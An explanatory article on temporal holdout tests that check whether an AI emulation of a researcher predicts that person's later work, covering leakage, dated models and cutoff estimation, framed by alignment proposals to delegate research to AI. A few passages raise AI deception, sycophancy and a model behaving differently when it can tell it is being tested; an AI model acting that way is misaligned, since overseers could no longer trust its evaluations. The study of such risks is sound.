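# Temporal holdout tests of whether a model predicts a researcher's later work

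## What is a temporal holdout test of an emulated researcher?

A temporal holdout test checks a model's predictions against events that happened after all of its training data. Here the model is an emulation, built to produce the judgments and research that a particular person would produce. The tester trains the emulation only on material from before a chosen date, called the cutoff, and compares its predictions with what the researcher went on to write or discover.

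### Why anyone wants an emulated researcher

Much of the interest comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, argues that society should try extremely hard to use AI labour on the problem. AI agents already do some of this work without imitating a particular researcher. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents had devised training methods that significantly reduced ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. Public benchmarks measure those failures, so the agents had a score to improve. Many alignment questions have no such score, so somebody has to decide whether to believe the AI's conclusion.

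Emulation offers a way around that difficulty because developers already have some idea of whose judgment they would trust. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Josh Clymer (2025) suggests sampling the brightest thinkers from every ideological camp, training agents to predict their actions, and letting the agents research and debate for a long time. He argues that, to the extent that the agents are faithful copies, trusting them is at least as good as the best arrangement in which developers trust people.

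In the comments under another of his posts, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Clymer gives the example of an AI that simulates Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, working for three months. That simulation builds one that can work for six months, and so on up to decades, so that each copy has to vouch for only a small step. Yudkowsky replied that a model able to play him successfully would already be dangerous, since a mind at that level begins to reflect on itself. Whether imitation learning is safe more generally remains disputed. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a forum post, argues that a good imitator of human decisions would have to recover something like the planning behind them. Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject that argument and five others in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*.

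Clymer's argument depends on the words "to the extent", because an emulation is not automatically faithful. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared real people's answers with those of their "digital twins", language models given detailed personal information about them. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without that information, and their answers correlated weakly with the people's own (r = 0.20 on average). An earlier study, which built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, had reported 85% accuracy on a standard social survey, relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. Correlation and accuracy measure different things. A generic model gets many answers right because people agree on a lot, so a twin can be highly accurate while capturing very little that is specific to the individual.

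A test of an emulated researcher can also go wrong if the emulation can look up the answers. *MirrorMind* (2025) builds models of individual scientists, partly by storing each one's publications as searchable passages. Such a system can answer a question about a published paper by finding the right passage, which may be useful but is weak evidence that it can predict what the scientist would think of a new problem. The test therefore has to use work that the emulation has not seen.

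### The steps

1. Choose a researcher and a cutoff. The person needs a substantial record on both sides of the date: enough before it to learn from, enough after it to check against.

2. Build the emulation from the earlier record alone. The restriction covers the general text behind the underlying language model as well as the person's own papers, since otherwise later information can reach the model (leakage).

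3. Elicit predictions and fix them. The tester settles the questions, the number of guesses and the scoring rule before opening the later record.

4. Compare the predictions with the later record, and also with predictions made from less information. One useful comparison is a matched-history control: the same prediction made from the record of a different researcher on similar topics. If the stranger's record does equally well, the emulation has learned the field and not the person.

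The second step is easy to do only partly. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) used data up to the end of 2019 to predict which transportation researchers would later write together, and checked the predictions against 2020–2025. The study rebuilt its coauthor network using only the earlier papers. It also refitted a small statistical correction to the papers' numerical representations, because a correction fitted on all years would have included information from the later ones. But the representations themselves came from a ready-made language model and were the same in both periods, so they could still contain information the model had learned from later papers.

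### Why the split has to follow the calendar

Machine-learning models are usually tested on a random share of the data, but this makes the test much too easy when the data are one person's papers. Suppose a researcher publishes a training method in 2017, shows in 2019 that it fails on long documents, and publishes a fix in 2020. A random split might put the 2019 paper in the test set and the other two in training. Because the 2020 paper opens by describing the failure, the training data would already contain the result the model is supposed to predict. A cutoff at the end of 2018 keeps both later papers out of the training data.

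The problem affects most test papers that have follow-ups. If a random split sends each paper to training with probability 0.8, a test paper with *f* follow-ups has at least one of them in training with probability 1 − 0.2^*f*. That is 80% for one follow-up, 96% for two and over 99% for three. A researcher's most influential papers, which a tester most wants the model to predict, tend to have the most follow-ups.

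*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) uses a stricter split by paper. It breaks papers into units of content called atoms and tests whether a model can match authors it never trained on to combinations of atoms. In the strictest version, the model sees some of an author's papers, and the target combination uses only atoms found in the author's other papers. The model still performed well above chance. The study presents this as evidence about what a researcher could do, which is weaker than evidence about what the researcher will do next.

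Another reason to split a researcher's work by date is that a random split does not test whether the model can generalise to later times. An emulation needs this ability to produce next year's research. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that language models do not learn from text in strict date order. A document's date is one more hidden fact for the model to infer, and it is unclear whether a model trained only on the past will generalise to later times.

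### Four things one might predict

"Later work" covers several targets, and a model could do well on one and badly on another.

The broadest target is the topic, meaning the question the person takes up. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests topic prediction for whole research communities. A system reads a community's literature up to a cutoff and offers up to five ranked ideas, which a language model then judges against later papers. The test covers 624 episodes in 52 topics. A system can succeed at forecasting a community's work by naming whatever is becoming fashionable, but to forecast one person's work it has to predict which of the fashionable questions, if any, that person will pick.

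The next thing to predict is the researcher's approach to a question once they have it. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) trains models on machine-learning papers from 2024 and scores their proposals by how closely they resemble papers from 2025. The input includes up to five earlier papers that the target paper cites, which is a considerable hint because choosing what to build on is part of a researcher's work. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* hides the experiments in AI safety papers and has models propose them, though its author conceded after a challenge that the cutoff dates first reported for the models were wrong.

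The result is what the work finds. Language models are already good at predicting results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that outperformed human experts at predicting which AI research ideas would work, including unpublished ones. But a result depends more on the world than on the person who obtained it. If a researcher ran an experiment expecting one outcome and got another, a faithful emulation should share the wrong expectation. Correctly predicting results is therefore evidence of scientific ability, but only weak evidence that a model resembles the researcher. A test of resemblance would ideally use what the researcher expected beforehand, but people seldom write this down.

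The remaining thing to predict is the researcher's judgment, including which of other people's arguments they accept, which papers they think flawed, and which research programmes they would drop. This may matter most for alignment, since Clymer wants AI advisers to help with questions such as whether to deploy a model. It is also where an emulation can most visibly be faithful to the researcher but wrong. In a hypothetical Yudkowsky put to Clymer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy believes in 2020 that human-level AI will arrive around 2050. It trains an AI only on its own writing, and its own judges reward reassuring answers. Yudkowsky asked how it would ever get an AI that tells it the date is groundless. A faithful emulation of its staff would repeat their view, and if the staff still held that view a few years later, a temporal holdout test would score the emulation as correct.

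### Where the idea comes from

Finance has long used the same procedure, called backtesting. An analyst runs a trading rule on old prices as though the later ones were unknown and sees how much money it would have made. Language models complicate this because most of them were trained on text about the period being tested. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu state that nobody can tell whether a model's good forecast reflects forecasting ability or recall when the data come from before its training cutoff. Finance researchers call the resulting error lookahead bias. Yan and Tang, in *DatedGPT*, cite a case in which a model was given company earnings calls from 2019 and asked for the risks of 2020, and 6.8% of its outputs mentioned COVID-19.

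The AI researcher Owain Evans applied backtesting to research and invention in a short talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, which treats the models of 2024 as current. He defines a vintage model as one trained only on text (and perhaps images) up to a particular date, such as 2019, 1900 or 200 AD. He proposes testing how well a model trained up to 2019 forecasts the next five years. He is especially interested in the first year of the pandemic, a novel situation that human forecasters often got wrong. For invention, he suggests testing whether a model trained up to 1989 can reinvent ideas now known to be good, such as the web, quantum computing and behavioural economics. A vintage model could also help to measure originality. Researchers could prompt it with what people knew just before special relativity appeared, add hints, and measure how surprising the theory is to the model. Demis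 Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also proposed a relativity test.

Evans acknowledges that a model might need 50 trillion words, far more than survive from most periods, and that a state-of-the-art training run might cost upwards of $200 million. He suggests having a weaker vintage model write extra training text, so that no modern model contaminates it. To save money, developers could train in date order and branch off a copy at each cutoff. A cheaper substitute would be to train a single model on text from all periods, with a date on every document, and prompt it for a given year, though Evans grants that this would not be a true vintage model. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, adopted his term "vintage" for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931.

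Evans's proposals concern what a whole civilisation went on to think. The idea of predicting one researcher developed separately, as a way to get work done. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a forum post, proposed simulating a superhuman alignment researcher with a text-predicting model. Hubinger and colleagues describe giving a model the observation that a researcher has started a project and asking it for the outcome one year later. This is the same operation as a temporal holdout prediction, but they wanted to use the output, and it could not be checked because the year had not happened yet. According to *The case for predictive models*, Hubinger and colleagues' paper got a mostly positive but muted reception, and its authors have largely moved to other subjects.

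Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* seems to be the earliest post to discuss both a temporal holdout and simulated researchers. To check whether AI agents are capable enough to replace human researchers, he suggests removing the AI safety research of 2024 from their training data and asking them to rediscover its results. He also imagines an AI that simulates particular members of a developer's safety team doing several years' worth of research. He doesn't use the holdout to test whether the simulations are faithful, and would instead have people inspect logs of what they did. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, which he wrote to answer a criticism in the comments on that post, extends the holdout to the alignment research of 2020–2025 and simulates the most reasonable humans instead of particular colleagues. Either holdout would test whether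 agents can rediscover the field's results, but not whether a simulated researcher would have written what the real one wrote. To check the simulated Yudkowsky, he suggests having ten three-month copies assess whether the six-month copy is as competent as it should be.

One commenter on the later post pointed out a problem with any such holdout. If an AI can tell original research from work that humans already know how to grade, it might behave differently on the two. Hiding enough knowledge to keep it from telling them apart could severely impair its ability to do research.

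### Which parts people have run

The experiments closest to the full test predict what bibliographic databases record, because that is easy to score. PreScience, a benchmark from the research institute Ai2, splits a scientific advance into four linked prediction tasks, starting with whom an author will work with next and which earlier papers the team will build on. It dates all the background data, so an author's citation count, for example, is the count on the day the paper appeared.

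The most direct evidence on single researchers comes from *MUSES* (Pandey, Kwon and Yu, 2026). In each case, a system is given the papers a researcher published before a certain date and ranks older works, from a pool of 2.33 million, as likely references for the next paper the researcher leads. That paper's title, text, coauthors and references stay hidden. The main count includes only works the researcher had never cited before, because a system could otherwise score well by repeating old bibliographies. The score is the hit rate at 100, the share of cases where at least one of the top 100 guesses is right. Methods that used the researcher's history reached 30–37%, against 5% for a list of the most cited works.

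Pandey and colleagues also ran a matched-history control, comparing each researcher's own record with those of three others on similar content. The researcher's own record predicted better. This held even for BM25, a word-matching formula that has no trained weights and so can't have learned about later work, which means some of the signal is specific to the individual. However, when the team pooled the guesses of all 24 methods, between 36% and 58% of cases still had no correct new work in any method's top 100, depending on how they defined a correct one. Adding the next paper's title to the history improved the rankings, and adding its abstract improved them further, which suggests that part of what shapes a project is not in the earlier publications.

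Predicting a reading list falls short of predicting a research idea, and a ranking formula does not emulate a researcher. Several of the stronger methods in *MUSES* also rely on language models that are newer than the papers they predict. Vintage models such as talkie come much closer to meeting the cutoff, but talkie is a general model of old text and does not emulate a particular scientist. No published study appears to have trained a model only on text from before a cutoff, used it to emulate a named researcher, and compared its predictions with that person's later work. Judgment has received the least attention of the four targets. Journals keep most peer reviews confidential, so a test of judgment would probably have to start with a researcher who argues in public.

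## Can a model be built that knows only what the researcher could have known?

A researcher's own papers are easy to sort by date, but the general text used to train a language model is much harder to control. Testers can deal with this in three ways. They can train a point-in-time model from scratch on old text and then adapt it to the researcher, which keeps out later knowledge but produces a weak model. They can take an existing model and wait for the researcher to write something new, which allows a strong model but takes years. Or they can tell a modern model to ignore whatever it learned after the cutoff, which takes little time or money but doesn't work.

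### Training a dated model from scratch

TiMaGPT, an early series of this kind, appeared in 2024. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents similar models for old Polish, describes TiMaGPT as twelve very small models trained on Wikipedia revisions and news, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022.

Yan and Tang worked on a larger scale with DatedGPT, a set of twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each one from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web pages, which they sorted by the date a web crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but this error is harmless because no page can be newer than its collection date. Training each model took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

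A model at this stage can only continue a text. Developers teach it to answer questions by training it further on example questions and answers, but modern examples can contain knowledge from after the model's cutoff year. Yan and Tang therefore made about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs for each year. A modern language model wrote them from that year's web pages, told to use only words from the page and a fixed list of connecting words, and a script discarded any pair that contained other words.

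In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to 1 trillion tokens. They trained on web pages in date order and saved copies of the model along the way, much as Evans had suggested. The full paper describes yearly copies from 2013 to 2024, while a version dated June 2026 describes monthly ones. The largest run took about 28,000 GPU-hours, which 1,000 GPUs could finish in a little over a day.

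Kelly and colleagues were less strict about the question-and-answer stage. They took existing examples and had a modern model remove those containing facts that could go out of date. They told this model to treat a sentence about a new feature of React 18, web software released in 2022, as timeless because a historical fact about technology won't change. A copy with a 2013 cutoff could therefore learn about later technology from the remaining examples, which a test on an AI researcher has to prevent.

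Kelly and colleagues say that a model without later knowledge performs almost as well as an ordinary one. Their scores support this for everyday common sense, but not for science. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 2024 versions of the two dated models and for two ordinary models, Meta's LLaMA-7B and Google's Gemma-3-4B.

| Test | DatedGPT (1.3B) | Kelly and colleagues (4B) | LLaMA-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
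|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 70.5 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 53.2 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| School science, easier questions (ARC-easy) | 52.0 | 54.4 | 72.1 | 81.8 |
| School science, harder questions (ARC-challenge) | 34.7 | 35.1 | 44.3 | 54.9 |

The 4-billion-parameter model is about one point behind Gemma on physical common sense and 20 to 27 points behind on school science. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects where guessing gives 25%, Yan and Tang measured 23.7% for their own 2024 model and 23.1% for Kelly and colleagues' model. These low scores probably reflect the models' small size rather than the date limit, since ordinary models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters scored only 23% to 27% on the same exam. Still, a model that scores no better than guessing is a poor starting point for emulating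 a scientist. Both dated models also read at most 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,600 words, so neither can process a whole research paper at once.

Evans acknowledged two obstacles to making these models much bigger, cost and a shortage of old text. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, add that developers collected much of the text used to train modern models only recently, so a historical frontier model may be impossible at any budget. The vintage model talkie is larger, but its training text is much too old for emulating a living researcher.

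Because dated models are weak, their successes are more informative than their failures. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, describe forecasts from their dated models as a conservative lower bound on what one could predict. Similarly, it would be impressive if an emulation built on such a model predicted a researcher's later work, but a failure might only mean that the model was too weak to follow the papers.

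A dated series lets researchers compare the same model with and without later text, which the other designs don't allow. Yan and Tang had models classify 61,290 sets of company headlines as good or bad news for the share price. When the previous year's model classified each year's headlines, a one-standard-deviation increase in its signal was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model classified all of them, the figure was 0.330, so later knowledge inflated the result by about a sixth. Kelly and colleagues found no such advantage when they built portfolios from their models' numerical representations of news, so the effect seems to depend on how one uses the model. It may also be larger in bigger models, since *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) cites evidence that they memorise more world knowledge.

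### How little of the model comes from the person

Suppose a researcher has written 100 papers of 10,000 words each. That is a million words, or about 1.3 million tokens. Against Kelly and colleagues' corpus the share is

1,300,000 / 1,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000013,

or roughly one part in a million. Even against the 100 billion tokens behind one DatedGPT model it is about one part in 77,000. Nearly all of an emulation's ability, including its command of English, its mathematics and most of what it knows about the field, must therefore come from other people's text. The person's papers can only steer it.

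Deleting the researcher's later papers alone would not stop leakage, because other people's text cites, summarises and builds on them. The general training text also has to cover the researcher's field. DatedGPT and the models from Kelly and colleagues were trained on web pages, not on a collection of scientific papers, so a tester would probably have to add the field's literature up to the cutoff.

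Steering need not change much of the model. Kelly and colleagues taught theirs to follow instructions with a method called low-rank adaptation, which would also suit a small personal record. It freezes each large table of weights, W₀, and learns a correction made from two thin tables, B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

Ordinary retraining would adjust about 16.8 million numbers in a 4,096 by 4,096 table. With the thin tables at a width of 16, which Kelly and colleagues used in their experiments, the method adjusts 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 128 times fewer. They cite evidence that the method disturbs a model's existing abilities less than full retraining does.

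Emulations of two different researchers built on the same base would therefore have almost everything in common and make many of the same predictions, so the matched-history control is essential.

### Waiting for papers that do not exist yet

The cleanest design is to predict papers that nobody has written yet. These can't be in the training data, so no special training is needed to exclude them. The tester adapts the best available model to everything the researcher has written so far, seals its predictions and waits. The researcher shouldn't see the predictions, since they might act on a good one.

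Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, call this kind of evaluation the gold standard for forecasting, but too slow to be practical. The delay is especially bad for a single researcher, because someone who leads four papers a year produces only twelve in three years. If an emulation's predictions matched six of the twelve, its hit rate would be 50%, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. By then the model would also be three years out of date, so few people would still want to know whether they could trust it.

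Researchers can avoid the wait by using an older model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses Llama 3.1, which has a cutoff of December 2023, and tests it on research results from 2024 onwards. By the end of 2026, such a model can be tested on almost three years of later papers, and it is far more capable than any DatedGPT model. This looks like the best available compromise for most researchers who are still publishing.

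The newest models have such recent training cutoffs that there is almost nothing left to test them on. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) contains 23,777 human-written puzzles, but only 254 of them date from May 2026 or later, and three of the nine models it evaluates have reported cutoffs after that date. A single researcher might have published only one or two papers in the same period.

Using an older model also means relying on its reported cutoff, which can be wrong and needs an audit. Even a correct cutoff is only a rough guide to what the model has seen. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting test, excludes any question that was already open before a model's cutoff, because relevant information may have entered the training data by then. Research projects also start long before their papers appear. A paper from February 2024 may have been a talk in the autumn of 2023 and a grant application before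 that. If the talk came before the cutoff, predicting the paper from it would not be leakage, but it would be much easier than predicting a new project, so a tester should count such papers separately.

Researchers now write with the help of language models, which further complicates the test. Kelly and colleagues, for example, acknowledge Claude's help in writing their paper. If a model contributes to a researcher's next ten papers, and the emulation runs on a similar model, some of the agreement between the papers and the emulation will come from the similarity between the models rather than from the researcher.

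### Telling a modern model to forget

A much easier approach would be to tell a current model that today is 1 January 2019. Li and colleagues tested whether models given this kind of instruction answer as if they really didn't know what happened later. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, so every model had probably seen the answers. The other 276 were settled after the latest cutoff, so no model had seen those answers.

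Li and colleagues scored each answer with the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability the model gives and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in scores between the two groups of questions. If it had worked fully, a model would have done equally well on both. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because heavily reported events have a stronger effect on a model.

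The later questions do not seem to have been harder, since human forecasters on Metaculus scored about the same on both groups (0.232 and 0.243). Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on these (0.136 against 0.204), although it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that neither could have seen. This difference is hard to explain except by leaked knowledge.

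Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the problem. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, over 98% of it contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. Models trained specifically to reason made fewer such references than the others but had a larger remaining gap, 0.097 against 0.067. So a tester can't rule out leakage in an emulation by checking that its arguments mention only old papers.

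Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, ran a test closer to research. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro a computer science topic and a pretended date, and asked for notable papers published earlier that year. They counted a list as a leak if any paper on it had first appeared on or after that date. Across 98 topics and five styles of prompt, every combination of model and prompt leaked at least 38% of the time, and GPT-4o leaked at least 80% of the time with every prompt. Explicitly forbidding later information raised Claude's leakage from 66% to 81%.

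The task is hard because the pretended date falls within the year in question, so the model has to get the month of each paper's publication right, and one error in a list of five or six counts as leakage. In another *ExAnte* task, which asked models for the date of an event that had not yet happened as of the pretended date, leakage was lower when the event was further away. With an explicit instruction, GPT-4o gave the true date 38% of the time when the event was a week ahead, but only 3.5% when it was a year ahead. Unfortunately, a researcher's next paper usually comes out soon after the cutoff.

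Newer models still leak. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, used an extended version of the date task with events 1 to 30 days ahead. Average leakage was 22% for GPT-5.4, 20.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then trained a small model to criticise answers that relied on later facts, and its leakage fell from 77% to under 1%. However, the task counts a leak only when the model states the true date, so a model can score perfectly by withholding it. Li and colleagues' results show that a model can still use a fact it doesn't state.

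For research, leakage matters more when later knowledge shapes a model's answers without being mentioned. A modern model asked to emulate a language researcher in 2016 could rate attention mechanisms as an unusually promising topic without mentioning the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested something similar with questions whose answers depend on later events but don't ask about them directly. GPT-4o chose the answer that fitted the cutoff date it was given 51% of the time. Having it first restate the cutoff and recall relevant facts from before that date raised this to 66%. Asking it to think step by step lowered it to 25%, possibly because the extra reasoning brought in later facts.

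Merchant and Levy propose a method between retraining and prompting. They run two small models alongside a large one. One small model, *p*, has trained on the material to forget and the other, *q*, on material to keep. At each step the method adjusts the large model's scores for the next token:

adjusted score = large model's score + α × (*q*'s score − *p*'s score)

If *p* gives a word a much higher probability than *q* does, the large model becomes less likely to produce it. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. The method made Google's Gemma much less likely to repeat company mergers that it had memorised. Researchers can list mergers, but they can't easily list everything a scientific field came to believe after 2019, including which ideas turned out to be dead ends. The correction can also turn into noise if the small models tend to format answers differently from the large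 one.

### What the emulation may read after the cutoff

Even a model whose training data ends exactly at the cutoff faces another difficulty, because researchers respond to later events. Suppose the cutoff is the end of 2021, and in 2023 an alignment researcher writes a paper about how ChatGPT, released in November 2022, misleads its users. An emulation with no information from after the cutoff can't predict that paper, but the researcher couldn't have written it without that information either. It would therefore be unfair to count this as a failure of the emulation.

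The alternative is to supply the later papers and events as input, which risks giving away the answer. If the tester supplies only the works that the target paper cites, the selection reveals what the researcher chose to build on. Supplying everything published in the field avoids that, but some of those papers may already discuss the researcher's own draft. The tester should therefore supply only material from before the first public trace of the project, such as a talk or a preprint.

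A whole field's output is too much for most models to read at once, so the tester needs a search tool to pick out the relevant parts. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) points out that training a language model only on text from before the cutoff protects a backtest only if the search tool is limited in the same way. A tool trained on later text might rank an obscure 2018 paper highly because of what it led to. Ordinary web search with a date filter can also leak later information, because people edit old pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) uses a language model to check retrieved text for events after the cutoff and for facts about earlier events that came out only later.

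Search tools, at least, already work well when trained only on data from before a cutoff date. In *SciTBERT*, Gebhart and Funk (2026) trained thirteen encoders, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, on scientific papers, patents and web pages. An encoder turns a document into a list of numbers so that a computer can find similar documents. These encoders have only 149 million parameters, so training them takes little compute. Each year has its own rules for splitting words into tokens, because rules based on later text can treat a future technical term as a familiar unit. Gebhart and Funk also trained a second version of each encoder on the citations that existed by its cutoff. The 2013 encoder trained this way was better on average at finding related documents than all the ordinary encoders they compared it with. An encoder can't propose a research idea, but it can be used to select the documents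 given to a dated emulation.

Moving the cutoff forward each year makes the problem smaller. Kelly and colleagues did this in their financial test, applying each year-end model to the next year's news. An emulation updated this way would never be more than about a year behind the researcher. However, it would be tested only on short-range predictions, and people who want an emulated alignment researcher want its judgment on problems much further ahead. The updates would also leave out the researcher's conversations, referee reports and failed experiments.

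A tester can find out how much the extra reading helps the emulation predict later work by running the test with and without it, and by giving the same reading to an emulation of a different researcher who works on similar topics. If reading about ChatGPT's release makes both emulations predict a paper about misleading chatbots, the tester learns very little about either person from the prediction. If only the right researcher's emulation predicts it, that researcher's earlier papers must have contributed to the prediction.

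## How can one tell whether later knowledge has leaked in?

A tester usually has to trust several dates, including the date on a web page, the date on a paper and the cutoff that a developer reports for a model. Any of these can be wrong. Handling documents more carefully fixes some of the errors, but when a model's training data is secret, the tester can only infer how late its knowledge runs from its answers to questions.

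### Old documents with new contents

A web page often keeps its original date when somebody edits it, so a search engine's date filter can let later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* measured how often this happens, using 393 forecasting questions with known answers. The study collected about 100 pages per question from Google, with the filter set to return only pages from before the question opened. A third of the pages contained later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave a strong hint about the outcome, and for 41% at least one page stated it. With DuckDuckGo's filter, these figures rose to 81% and 55%.

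These leaks greatly improved forecasts. The study tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. When the model read only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, barely better than answering 50% every time. When it read the pages with strong hints or answers, its score improved to 0.108.

Some leaks are hard to filter out. The text of one 2016 news article had not changed, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which revealed the answer to a question about whether one would start by 2024. Similarly, if a 2025 biography of a researcher leaves out a project from 2018, the omission suggests that the project was unsuccessful.

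Pages also leak more as they age. Later information appeared on 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 27% for questions from 2025. A tester who picks an early cutoff to get plenty of later papers therefore faces more leakage. The study recommends searching frozen copies of the web with reliable time stamps.

Later knowledge can also leak in through revisions to a paper. The first draft of *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), dates from December 2025, but the June 2026 version has a new title and discusses work published in 2026. Anyone who downloads the current file and dates it by the first draft lets in six months of later knowledge.

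Bibliographic databases also leak later knowledge. Today's citation counts show which of a researcher's early papers turned out to matter, and a current affiliation may show where the person went next. Counts as of a given date, like those in PreScience, avoid the citation problem.

Search rankings can reflect later knowledge too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only with the pandemic. They suggest using simple word matching or an older search model, and accept that the search results may be much worse.

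### Training after the reported cutoff

Developers train a chat model in stages, and the reported cutoff may cover only the first, so a tester needs the cutoff for all the training data. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) reports that the main training data for Meta's Llama 2 ends in September 2022, but the data used to tune its answers runs to July 2023. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives a cutoff of February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for all training data.

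Even a model with a correct cutoff may receive later facts in its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a provider places before a conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported prompt for Claude that mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although Claude's cutoff was then November 2024. Testers can avoid this by running a downloaded model with a prompt they wrote themselves.

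### Traces of one person's work

A researcher's papers often circulate long before their official publication dates. If a paper appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2024, a model with a 2023 cutoff may have been trained on the whole preprint, even though the journal date falls after the cutoff. The tester therefore has to date each paper by its first public version and check for earlier talks, drafts and grant abstracts.

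These traces can also bring later information into the emulation's inputs. The US National Science Foundation's page for a grant shows both the original abstract and publications that came out of the project. Forum posts, where much alignment research appears, collect comments for years. A coauthor's later paper may describe a joint project in detail.

Hiding the researcher's name is unlikely to help. When Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from transcripts of earnings calls, GPT-4 still identified the company 70% of the time, and 61% of the time when they removed product names too. A researcher's favourite terms and habit of citing their own work would probably be just as revealing.

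### Choosing with hindsight

A collection of old texts can carry information about the future if somebody chose the texts later. Sarkar and Vafa give an example from finance. Poor profits are more likely to close a small firm than a large one, so if a corpus covers only firms that survived, the small firms in it did unusually well. A model trained on that corpus will be too optimistic about small firms. A corpus of 2018 papers with over 100 citations today has the same flaw. It leaves out most of the ideas that failed, so a model trained on it learns which way the field was heading.

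Later knowledge can also bias the choice of researcher. Suppose 100 people were working on an unfashionable method in 2005, 20 of them stuck with it, and it later became a great success. A tester looking for a well-known subject today will probably pick one of the 20. An emulation that always predicts more of the same would be right about that person but wrong about the 80 who gave up the method. Requiring a long record on both sides of the cutoff also excludes everyone who left research.

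A better method is to draw subjects at random from a list that someone could have compiled at the cutoff, such as everyone who had published ten papers in the field by then. The tester should also report how many of them stopped publishing.

Questions can also reveal their own answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody could know in 2035 that the answer was no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this type of flaw. In a dataset that a language model generated from news reports, even weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

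If a tester writes yes-or-no questions from a researcher's later papers, most of the answers will be yes, so an emulation can score well by always answering yes. The test therefore needs just as many plausible questions whose answer is no, ideally written by someone who hasn't seen the later work.

### Estimating the cutoff from perplexity

Developers report cutoffs to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and don't guarantee that it has seen nothing later. The date at which a model's knowledge of a given source actually ends is its effective cutoff for that source. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimate it from perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

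perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token *i* after reading the ones before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Text that a model has seen in training usually has a lower perplexity than similar text that it hasn't.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every page, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, and averaged the rest. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff.

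The method worked well on models trained on the Pile, an open dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, repeated three times. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from that month. For the RedPajama models, it was lowest on text from mid-2019, although their training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Web crawls contain many old copies of pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences. Over 80% of RedPajama's Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

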